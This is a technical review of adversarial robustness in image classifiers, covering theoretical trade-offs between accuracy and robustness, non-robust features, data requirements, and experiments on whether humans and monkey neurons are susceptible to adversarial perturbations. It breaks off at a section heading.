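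A network trained on 50 million random points made no errors on 20 million new ones. It was then attacked using PGD with an extra rule that kept each point on its own sphere, so the true label couldn't change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

The explanation is geometric. On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so nearly all points lie close to any given equator. To keep a fixed share of errors as far as possible from everything else, the best arrangement is a cap around one pole. But a cap that covers even 1% of the sphere reaches almost down to the equator, where most points are. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier has accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere,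 the average distance to its nearest error is at most of order

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

however it arranges its errors. This resembles the limit for noisy copies of a single image, but applies to the data itself instead of added noise.

In 500 dimensions, the formula gives a distance of about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million, so reducing errors ten-thousandfold only doubles the distance. In 60 trained networks of three designs, the errors were almost as far away as the error rates allowed. On this data, a classifier can therefore become much more robust only by becoming more accurate.

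This seems to contradict the example from Tsipras and colleagues, in which high accuracy forces low robustness, but the two results use different kinds of data. The spheres are separated, so a perfect classifier exists and any error is avoidable. In the Tsipras example, the classes overlap after an attack, so the last few points of standard accuracy have to come from features that an attacker can reverse.

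A network can classify the spheres perfectly, but it is hard to tell when one does. A simpler network, whose boundary is an ellipsoid, learned a perfect solution when it had unlimited training points. After training on only one million points, it still made no errors in 20 million random tests, even though well over half of the 500 numbers that set the shape of its boundary were wrong, because the mistakes cancelled out on a typical input. In another run, the network started at a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. Its average loss fell but its worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors.

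The bound doesn't carry over directly to real images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial error set that contains 1% of the digits but whose average $\ell_2$ distance from the digits is 6.59. A trained network with a similar error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Unlike data on a sphere, handwritten digits vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors can lie far from most of the data. An MNIST network with the same accuracy could therefore be far more robust than that one, though not perfectly robust, because its test error is still nonzero.

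### What still causes a trade-off with unlimited data

Two papers from October 2026 clarify when adversarial training still lowers standard accuracy with unlimited data. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) studied simplified transformers that learn each new task from labelled examples in their input. The inputs of each class follow a normal distribution, and the attacker's perturbations are limited in $\ell_2$ norm. Kumano proved that adversarial training lowers standard accuracy, even with unlimited data, if the useful features have at least two different variances, but not if they all have the same variance.

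The reason doesn't depend on transformers. Suppose that the features vary independently, and that feature $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ for one class, mean $-\mu_i$ for the other, and variance $\lambda_i$. The best linear score gives it the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau},$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attacker and grows with the budget. Without an attacker, a small but very steady feature gets a large weight because its variance is tiny. An attacker can exploit that large weight, so the robust classifier reduces it. If all the variances are equal, $\tau$ shrinks all the weights by the same factor and the decision boundary stays where it was. Bhagoji and colleagues had already traced non-robust features to this mismatch between the way the data varies and the norm that limits the attacker.

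Two features are enough to show the effect. Let one have mean 1 and variance 1, and the other mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. With an $\ell_2$ budget of about 0.54, $\tau$ is 1, and the formula gives these results:

| Classifier | Weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker | 1 and 20 | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Best against the attacker | 0.50 and 0.20 | 86.0% | 69.2% |

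No amount of data would recover the 12.7 points of standard accuracy while keeping the best possible robust accuracy. If the variances were equal, robust accuracy would still be lower than standard accuracy, but the same classifier would maximize both.

In Kumano's experiments on two-class photograph tasks from Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training also lowered standard accuracy, from 77.4% to 67.0%, while raising robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. These networks had limited data, so the drop in standard accuracy may not come from the mechanism in the theorem.

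Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, bounded the distance between the best robust boundary and the best standard one. They allowed classifiers of any shape and assumed that the classes overlap, with the balance between them changing steadily across the boundary. The robust boundary lies within a distance proportional to $\epsilon$ of the standard boundary if the standard boundary is smooth, and within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ if it has corners.

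The result bounds how far the boundary moves, and a short calculation then bounds the loss of accuracy. At the best standard boundary both labels are equally likely, so moving it slightly reduces accuracy very little. The accuracy lost by mislabelling a point grows with its distance from the original boundary, so the total loss grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. The loss is at most of order $\epsilon^2$ for a smooth boundary and of order $\epsilon$ for one with corners.

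This is consistent with Kumano's theorem, which proves that there is a loss but not that it is large. In the two-feature example, lowering the budget from 0.54 to 0.018 reduces the loss of standard accuracy from 12.7 points to less than 0.01 points.

This result is also compatible with the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which covers every classifier, although Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers. The two results are compatible because what counts as a "small" perturbation depends on the data. In the smooth case, the constant in front of $\epsilon$ can grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. With 10,000 faint features, a budget of 0.06 is tiny for each feature but large enough to swap the classes. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the usual budget of 0.031 could also be too large for the smooth-case result to give a useful limit.

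## If such a classifier exists, why does training not find it?

If an accurate and robust classifier for photographs exists, as the distances between the classes suggest, ordinary and adversarial training both fail to find it, perhaps for different reasons. Researchers have proposed four explanations. Ordinary training may produce classifiers that use any pattern that predicts the label, however fragile. Datasets may be too small. Many solutions fit the data, and training may arrive at the wrong one. Finally, robust classifiers may need larger networks or more computation than anyone has used.

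### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

The ordinary loss depends only on how well a network predicts labels. If a faint texture that no person would notice predicts "cat" as well as a pair of ears does, using it lowers the loss just as much. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that attacks work largely by altering such textures.

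For a task with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, they define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A useful, non-robust feature agrees with the label on average, but an attacker can make it disagree:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0 \quad\text{but}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0.$$

The average of the faint features in the data of Tsipras and colleagues is an example.

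To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which almost every label looks wrong to a person. They picked a target label for each training image, say "dog" for a photograph of a cat. They then changed the image very slightly, until an ordinarily trained network classified it as a dog, and stored it with the label "dog". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

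In one version, the target class was random, so the visible content of an image was almost no help in predicting its new label. In the other, every class had a fixed target, so all cats might be relabeled as dogs. A network that learned to rely on visible content in this second version would label every cat in the test set a dog and score close to zero.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet test images |
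|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in ordinary images and predicts their labels.

A companion experiment tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training image, the researchers adjusted an unrelated image until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these rebuilt images gave a network with good standard accuracy and a fair amount of robustness on normal test images. Training on images rebuilt with an ordinary network instead gave good accuracy but almost no robustness. So ordinary training can produce a robust network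 if robust features are nearly all it can learn from the data. But the method requires a robust network to rebuild the images, so it doesn't show how to find robust features without adversarial training.

### What the replies established

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several replies published in the online journal *Distill* in August 2019, tested whether the perturbations had also added traces of robust features. With random targets, a linear classifier limited to ten provably robust features and trained on the relabelled images scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, which shows that they had. With fixed targets it scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% result, which came from fixed targets, is therefore more trustworthy, although it is the lower of the two.

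Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. He trained a network for only two epochs, to 63.1% test accuracy, used it to relabel the training images, and kept only the 18,768 images it got wrong. A new network trained on these images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% test accuracy. Wallace explains this as distillation, in which the wrong labels carry information about the first network, and the new network partly recovers what the first had learned.

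Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept this description in *Discussion and Author Responses* but don't consider it an objection. They argue that if the first network's perturbations exploited only its own quirks, a network distilled from them would learn those quirks and fail on ordinary images.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed such perturbations by modifying PGD so that each one had to fool one network while ten others still gave the right answer. With the usual limit of 8/255 per pixel, these perturbations fooled their target network 98.6% of the time, but moved a freshly trained network to the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment, in which each class takes the label of the next class.

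| Perturbations in the training set | Test accuracy on true labels | Test accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, $\ell_\infty$ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method, $\ell_\infty$ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary PGD, $\ell_2$ | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method, $\ell_2$ | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on Nakkiran's perturbations learned only the visible content. The rows for ordinary PGD also qualify the original result, because they show that networks do not always favor non-robust features. The networks relied on these features slightly more than on visible content with $\ell_2$ perturbations, but less with $\ell_\infty$ ones.

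Nakkiran also built a task whose data has no fragile patterns in any ordinary sense. The images are all black or all white, coded as −1 and +1, with noise of up to 0.1 added to each pixel. One label in ten is wrong. A simple test of brightness would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changes of 0.01 per pixel were then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust if training stopped after one epoch. The fully trained network had bent its decision boundary around individual images to fit the wrong labels.

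Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that correcting overfitting and other faults would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. The replies do not refute this claim.

These relabelling experiments all depend on a first network, which may bias their results. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, found similar evidence in the images themselves. They split CIFAR-10 images into principal components, directions in image space ordered by how much the images vary along them. Discarding the 512 strongest directions leaves about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network trained on the remainder reached about 85% test accuracy. A network trained on just the 1,024 weakest directions reached 39%, although they hold 0.02% of the variance, too little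 for any robust classification. With only the 16 strongest directions, which hold 72% of the variance, a network fitted its training images almost perfectly but scored 43% on new ones.

Fragile but useful patterns are a good explanation for why ordinary training does not produce robust networks, but they don't explain why adversarial training falls short, since it penalises a network for relying on them. If robust features alone could identify nearly every photograph, adversarial training ought to find them and lose almost no accuracy.

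### Robustness can need far more data

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training works on the training images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide residual network that classified nearly all of its training images correctly under PGD attack. Its accuracy on test images under the same kind of attack was 47%, about 50 points lower. Its accuracy on unperturbed test images was about 87%, so most of the failure to generalize was in robustness.

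They showed how this can happen with a very simple source of data. Each input has $d$ values. For label $y$, the input is

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g,$$

where $\theta$ is an unknown vector of length $\sqrt{d}$ and $g$ is standard normal noise. The obvious way to learn is to multiply each training input by its label, average the results, and use that average as the weights of a linear classifier.

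Suppose $d = 10{,}000$, every entry of $\theta$ is +1 or −1, and $\sigma = 5$. A single example then gives very poor weights, because each is the true value of ±1 plus noise five times as large. But the errors in the 10,000 weights mostly cancel when the classifier computes its score, so its standard accuracy is about 99.99%. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights. The errors don't cancel in that sum, and they make it four times as large as it would be with the true weights, so robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging four examples raises robust accuracy to about 29%, and averaging 16 raises it above 99.99%, so a robust classifier exists, but one example is too few to find it.

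The gap widens with dimension. One example remains enough for high standard accuracy as long as $\sigma$ grows no faster than $d^{1/4}$. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and robustness requires this to stay below a fixed level, so $n$ must grow like $\sigma^2$, which is $\sqrt{d}$. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning method does much better. Up to constants, the number of examples needed for a budget $\epsilon$ lies between

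$$\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \quad\text{and}\quad \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

With fewer than the lower figure, every method has a robust error close to one half.

The result depends on the data. If every value is exactly +1 or −1 instead of normally distributed, a classifier can round each value before using it, which undoes any change smaller than 1. A single example is then enough for both accuracy and robustness. A linear classifier can't round, so it still needs many examples to be robust. Adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on the MNIST digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

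Training can also need less data when the classes are further apart. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, proved that if a linear boundary leaves a margin larger than the attacker's maximum perturbation, the number of examples needed depends on how much larger the margin is, not on the dimension. The dimension-dependent gap mentioned earlier arises when the margin is only just large enough to cover that perturbation.

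In the worst case, training can't find a robust classifier without seeing nearly every possible input. Prach and Lampert consider inputs with $d-1$ large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. The label is an arbitrary function of the large features, and the tiny feature has the same sign as the label. Reading the tiny feature gives perfect standard accuracy. A robust classifier can't rely on it and has to know the function, which requires examples of nearly all of the $2^{d-1}$ combinations of large features. With 23 features there are about 4.2 million combinations, so 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of them, and on average no learning method can exceed 50.6% robust accuracy. Real photographs are surely more regular than an arbitrary function, so the example shows only how large the gap between standard and robust accuracy can be.

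Prach and Lampert measured how certified accuracy on real images depends on the amount of training data. They trained networks with bounded sensitivity on subsets of CIFAR-10, holding total computation constant. Each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.14 by about 5 points, and their best result was around 62%. At that rate, reaching 92% would take six more doublings, or 3.2 million images, and probably more, because each doubling helps less at high accuracy. Training for longer on the same images helped much less than adding images.

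### Fitting every point and still choosing badly

A modern network has so many parameters that many different settings of them can fit its training set perfectly. The training procedure's inductive bias determines which setting it finds, and adding correctly labeled data can lead it to a worse one. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues give a three-dimensional example of this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*.

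Suppose the correct output is a weighted sum of three inputs, with weights 1, 0 and 1. The training set has one point, (0, 0, 1), whose correct output is 1. Many sets of weights fit this point, and we choose the one with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm, which gradient descent also finds if it starts from zero. The learned weights are then 0, 0 and 1.

If the inputs have mean zero and vary independently, the expected squared error on new inputs is the squared error in each weight times the variance of that input. With variances of 1 and 10 for the first two inputs, it is

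$$1\cdot(1-0)^2 + 10\cdot(0-0)^2 = 1.$$

Now add the point (1, 1, 0), whose correct value is also 1. It plays the part of a perturbed copy that keeps its label. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the smallest weights that do so are ½ and ½, so the error becomes

$$1\cdot\left(1-\tfrac12\right)^2 + 10\cdot\left(0-\tfrac12\right)^2 = 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75.$$

The new point has no noise and agrees with the truth, which the learner could still represent exactly. The error nearly triples because the preference for small weights splits the total equally between the first and second weights, although a mistake in the second adds ten times as much error as the same mistake in the first. With both variances equal to 1, the extra point would have cut the error from 1 to 0.5. One more independent point would determine all the weights and remove the error, so the harm comes from the combination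 of limited data and a badly matched preference.

Unlabelled data can correct the preference because it shows how much each input varies. Robust self-training uses it this way, training a second, robust classifier to match the ordinary classifier's labels on the unlabelled images and to resist perturbations.

In the example, this means choosing weights that fit both points while staying as close as possible to the ordinary learner's predictions on new inputs. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the first two weights, the learner minimises $w_1^2 + 10\,w_2^2$ subject to $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The solution is $w_1 = 10/11$ and $w_2 = 1/11$, which reduces the error from the ordinary learner's 1 to 1/11, or about 0.09.

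Raghunathan and colleagues proved that for linear regression without noise, and with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher standard error than the ordinary learner that labelled the data. They also proved that its robust error equals its standard error. The method moves from the ordinary solution to the nearest one whose predictions don't change under perturbations, with distance measured by the difference in predictions. The solutions with this property form a flat set that includes the true solution, so moving to the nearest point in the set can't increase the distance to the true solution.

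The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, but the method helps them too. The table shows results for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, tested with 20-step PGD at 8/255. The last three rows use 500,000 extra unlabelled images.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
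| Ordinary self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Here the ordinary network received the same extra images, so the comparison is fair. PGD training lowers standard accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and by 4.6 points with them. The extra images therefore remove less than half of the loss, whereas the theorem for linear regression shows the loss disappearing completely.

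Raghunathan and colleagues also found that the loss of standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the labelled training set grew, which suggests it might vanish with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues had seen the opposite trend, mostly on MNIST. Both results could be right if the loss first grows with more data and then shrinks. Min and colleagues proved in 2020 that this happens in a simple model with a weak attacker, but that a strong enough attacker causes a loss that never disappears.

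### Larger networks and harder computation

A robust classifier may exist but be too complicated for the networks people train. Suppose two inputs are each +1 or −1 at random, the label is their product, and a third input is 0.01 times the label. A linear classifier can read the third input and always be right. An attacker who can change that input by 0.01 can set it to zero, and then no linear classifier is right on more than three of the four combinations of the first two inputs. A classifier that multiplies the first two inputs is perfectly accurate and withstands this attack.

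In a separate 2019 paper, *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds with Simplicity*, Nakkiran made the general argument that simple classifiers may achieve accuracy, or some robustness, where only a more complex one achieves both. According to Prach and Lampert, many proofs of this kind use data like theirs, in which a faint feature reveals the answer to an otherwise hard problem.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect robustness to the number of parameters. They consider a network with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow. For a broad class of data with $d$ dimensions, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

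$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Fitting the labels of $n$ training examples takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them with a function that is nowhere steep takes about $nd$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 154 million, more than many of the networks in use have. However, the formula leaves out constants, and images may have far fewer effective dimensions than pixel values. A large Lipschitz constant also shows only that the function is steep somewhere, possibly far from typical images.

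Even with enough data and a large enough network, computation could be an obstacle. If the rule resembles a cipher, the examples may determine it completely while no efficient procedure can recover it. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) constructs a task of this type. In that task, an accurate linear classifier is easy to learn, and a few examples are enough in principle to determine a robust one, but a broad family of learning algorithms can't find the robust one in reasonable time. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs is such a task.

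In a 2018 exchange recounted in the 2024 forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that classifying all perturbed images correctly takes a bigger network, and hence more data, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI safety, expected that no feasible amount of computing power would remove errors on perturbed images from networks trained by gradient descent. The CIFAR-10 scaling laws partly support Christiano's view, since robustness keeps improving with scale, but they also predict a plateau.

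### Telling the explanations apart

Accuracy under attack on the training images is the most informative single measurement. If a network can't classify even those images correctly under attack, it is too small or its training procedure is too weak. If it can, but fails on new images under attack, either there was too little training data or training found the wrong solution among those that fit the data.

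Current networks lack robustness mostly on images they weren't trained on. Prach and Lampert trained a network with bounded sensitivity that had almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images even at radius 1, seven times their usual radius, but much lower accuracy on test images. Network size is therefore not the bottleneck with 50,000 training images, though it could become one with far more data, because a larger training set takes more parameters to fit. The design of such networks isn't the bottleneck either, since a single architecture reached either 93.2% standard accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy, depending on the loss.

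To test whether training fails for lack of data or because it favours the wrong classifiers, an experiment must change the training objective but keep the images the same. The work on robust self-training includes a comparison close to this. Robust self-training with TRADES used 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels assigned by an ordinary classifier, and reached 89.7% standard and 63.1% robust accuracy. An alternative method used the same images without those labels, and trained the network only to keep its predictions on them unchanged under perturbation. It reached 83.2% and 56.5%. The labels contained no new human judgements, because the classifier that assigned them was trained on the original labelled images. This suggests that the extra images were of little use until the objective also steered the network towards a good solution, but the evidence is not conclusive because the methods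 may differ in other details of training.

Some training images are also more useful than others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks misclassified them during training. They then removed 10,000 images and trained with PGD on the rest.

| Images removed | Standard accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
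|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing a fifth of the data improved robustness, so quantity is not all that matters. The hard images raise standard accuracy and lower robust accuracy, as non-robust features do. Lee and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can only memorise these images. The network's robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images rose to as much as 100% when the training set included them, and was 0% when it did not. Part of that contrast arises because Lee and colleagues chose the images that are hardest for networks.

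A further test is less open to this objection. Networks were trained from scratch on only the 10,000 hardest or only the 10,000 easiest images. Ordinary training reached 77.6% test accuracy with the hard images and 78.5% with the easy ones. Adversarial training reached 61.6% standard and 39.6% robust accuracy with the easy images, but only 19.9% and 8.7% (below chance) with the hard ones. The hard images therefore contain patterns that predict labels on new images, but adversarial training could extract almost nothing robust from them.

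Lee and colleagues assume in their theory that hard images have no robust features, but the results would look the same if those features existed and were too complicated to learn from 10,000 examples. Training on many more images of the same difficulty could distinguish these explanations. If robust accuracy on unseen hard images then rose well above chance, the earlier failure would be due to a shortage of data. If it stayed at chance in small networks but rose in larger ones, the cause would be network size. If it never rose, either the images would have no robust features or no known training method could find them. Testing whether people can recognise the same images under attack would help to decide which.

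## Are humans both accurate and robust?

There is still no firm evidence that people are both accurate and robust. They seem to recognise nearly every ordinary photograph, and they resist most perturbations that fool ordinary networks. But nobody has measured human robust accuracy, and images made with robust networks can change what most people see. If people do turn out to be both accurate and robust, then one system can have both properties. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that firm evidence of human resistance would be an "existence proof" for a similar mechanism in machines.

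### Why people are hard to test

Elsayed and colleagues count a person's answer about a perturbed image as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the unmodified image. They do not define an adversarial example as an image on which a classifier disagrees with human judgement, because that would rule out adversarial examples for humans. Their definition works only while the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows. If everyone who studies a perturbed picture of a dog for as long as they like calls it a cat, there is no other standard for deciding whether they were fooled or the picture now shows a cat, since the correct labels in an image dataset come from people.

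Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, shows that the usual scoring against original labels gives odd results when images are changed a lot. He altered CIFAR-10 images until they looked like coloured noise, choosing changes that kept the attacked network's answer the same. That network stayed at 100% accuracy, while a separately trained network fell to 48.5% at the largest perturbation size. A pilot with five people also found a gap between the attacked network and human viewers. The attacked network scored higher than the people by the original labels, but this is hardly evidence of better vision.

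The other difficulty is that PGD needs gradients, which nobody can compute for a human brain. Experimenters therefore make perturbations using networks and hope that they also fool people. Transferred perturbations like these are a weak test of a network's robustness, as the guided denoiser's failure under a direct attack showed. Human accuracy on them is likewise only an upper limit on human robust accuracy.

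There is a theoretical reason to suspect that people, too, misclassify images very close to ones they get right. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) points out that Ford and colleagues' argument about errors in noise applies to any classifier, human or machine. Suppose a person mislabels 1% of the copies of a 224 × 224 photograph with noise of standard deviation 0.2 on each pixel value. The noise has a typical length of about 78, but by the isoperimetric inequality at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.47 of an image that the person gets wrong. The argument is only approximate for people, who may answer differently when they see the same image twice, and it concerns noisy pictures rather than clean ones.

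### Attacks borrowed from ordinary networks

Elsayed and colleagues designed their perturbations to transfer from neural networks to humans. They made each one fool ten networks at once, and gave the networks an extra first layer that imitates how the eye blurs things away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The 38 participants saw each image for about 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering random patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog.

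Any noise makes a briefly shown image harder to recognise, so the researchers also tested each perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped version contains the same amount of noise but no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the unflipped perturbations succeeded on 57% to 89%.

People made more mistakes with the unflipped perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues put the increase in the error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points, probably using the same data, since their first experiment has the same number of participants in every group. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog". They picked the targeted class more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than degrade the picture.

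With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people who have time to look may be fundamentally more robust, or may be just as vulnerable to attacks that networks of this kind can't produce. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In a later version with no time limit, 50 people misclassified 13.5% of cat and dog images with the attack and 8.9% with the flipped control. Veerabadran and colleagues caution that perturbations this large may simply cover important parts of the picture.

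They therefore used smaller perturbations, from 2/255 to 16/255, and a more sensitive test. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they wanted, and chose the one that looked more like a given class. For example, they might see two versions of a photograph of an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and be asked which looked more like a cat. Since both versions show the same omelette, the visible object can't guide the choice, so the test can detect even a faint influence from the perturbation.

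Nearly 400 people took part in each of three such experiments. On average, they chose the version that networks favoured roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. In the two-target experiment, even changes of 2/255 had a detectable effect, with 52% of choices following the perturbation. When a network that was not used to make the images was tested, its choices followed the perturbation 85.3% of the time.

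This is good evidence that people are sensitive to adversarial perturbations, but not that the perturbations fool them. When participants had to label single images, they made relatively few errors even at 16/255, which is twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10 and four times the usual budget for ImageNet. People could recognise omelettes with perfect accuracy and still shift from 50% to 52% when choosing between two images of omelettes.

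In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people can guess a machine's wrong answer. Across eight experiments with 1,800 people, participants mostly could. In the first, they saw abstract patterns that a network had classified as familiar objects, and chose between the network's label and a random alternative. They picked the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With altered handwritten digits, 89% of participants guessed the network's misreading more often than chance.

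Someone can plainly see a 4 and still guess that a machine read it as a 7, so these results are weak evidence about human robustness. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could guess the machine's answers when an attack makes tiny changes to every pixel. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found the agreement between humans and machines weak and highly variable. It dropped to near chance once they controlled for factors such as the choice of images and answer options.

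### Attacks made with robust networks

Perturbations made with adversarially trained networks had much larger effects. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed perturbed photographs to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine animal categories. At an $\ell_2$ length of 30, the largest used, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the researchers targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same length from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

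The disruption was about the same at any viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so short viewing doesn't explain it. The size of the change doesn't explain it either, since people tolerate random changes of the same size.

The more serious objection is that the pictures may really have changed class, in which case people who give a new label are not making a mistake. A perturbation of length 30 typically changes each pixel value by about 20/255 and moves the image about five times as far as the corners of the usual ImageNet box. *Adversarially trained neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier analysis by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, which showed that above a length of about 20 an attacker can change people's answers just by pasting another object into the picture.

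Gaziv and colleagues tested a cruder method at the same budget, blending in a real photograph of the target category, and it had no effect. This is only a partial answer, because blending spreads the change over the whole image while pasting concentrates it in one place. But their own perturbations began to work at lengths well below 30. The share of people choosing the target category passed 10% at a length of about 9, which is between the lengths needed to reach the corners of the 4/255 box (6.1) and the 8/255 box (12.2).

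Perturbations had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as they changed a robust network's. That network was a separately trained copy of the one used to make the perturbed images, so the attack was better suited to it than to people. An attack designed for human vision could reduce or eliminate the human advantage.

The same technique can also make people more accurate. In *L-WISE* (2024), perturbations that raised a robust network's score for the correct class had this effect, and larger budgets helped more. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes a step towards attacks on individuals. The researchers showed people images near the boundaries between a network's classes, fine-tuned networks on the group's answers and then on one person's, and used the results to steer that person's choices. Fine-tuning improved the predictions by only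 about 4% for the group and 2% for individuals, so these networks are still far from giving an attacker the equivalent of a person's gradients.

### Attacks aimed at neurons

Guo and colleagues got closer to a direct attack by recording from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway primates use to recognise objects. On each of the experiment's six days, they fitted a network to the recorded responses, used it to design perturbations for each site, showed the monkey the perturbed images and refitted the network to the new responses. At the smallest perturbation size, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last, so an experiment that stopped early would have badly underestimated their sensitivity.

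The researchers compared each site's largest response to a perturbation with its normal variation from image to image. By this measure, the sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The comparison favours the monkey because the researchers had full access to the artificial units but attacked the neurons through an imperfect model, so the neurons' true sensitivity can only be higher.

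A perturbation of length 2.5, less than half the distance to the corners of the 4/255 box, was typically enough to make a site respond to its least preferred category as strongly as to its favourite. When the perturbation had length 1, people could not tell the perturbed images from the originals (51% correct, where guessing gives 50%).

It is puzzling that perception seems so stable if single neurons are this easy to disturb. Guo and colleagues suggest that primate recognition may be less robust than people assume, or that the brain corrects the errors when it combines many neurons. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) showed in three monkeys that nearly imperceptible image changes can also push a group of about ten sites towards a chosen pattern of activity. The typical shift was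 2.7 times the normal spread of responses, with much smaller side effects. This makes simple averaging across neurons a less convincing explanation for stable perception, but ten sites are a tiny sample of the cortex, and a change in neural activity need not change what an animal perceives.

### How well robust networks stand in for people

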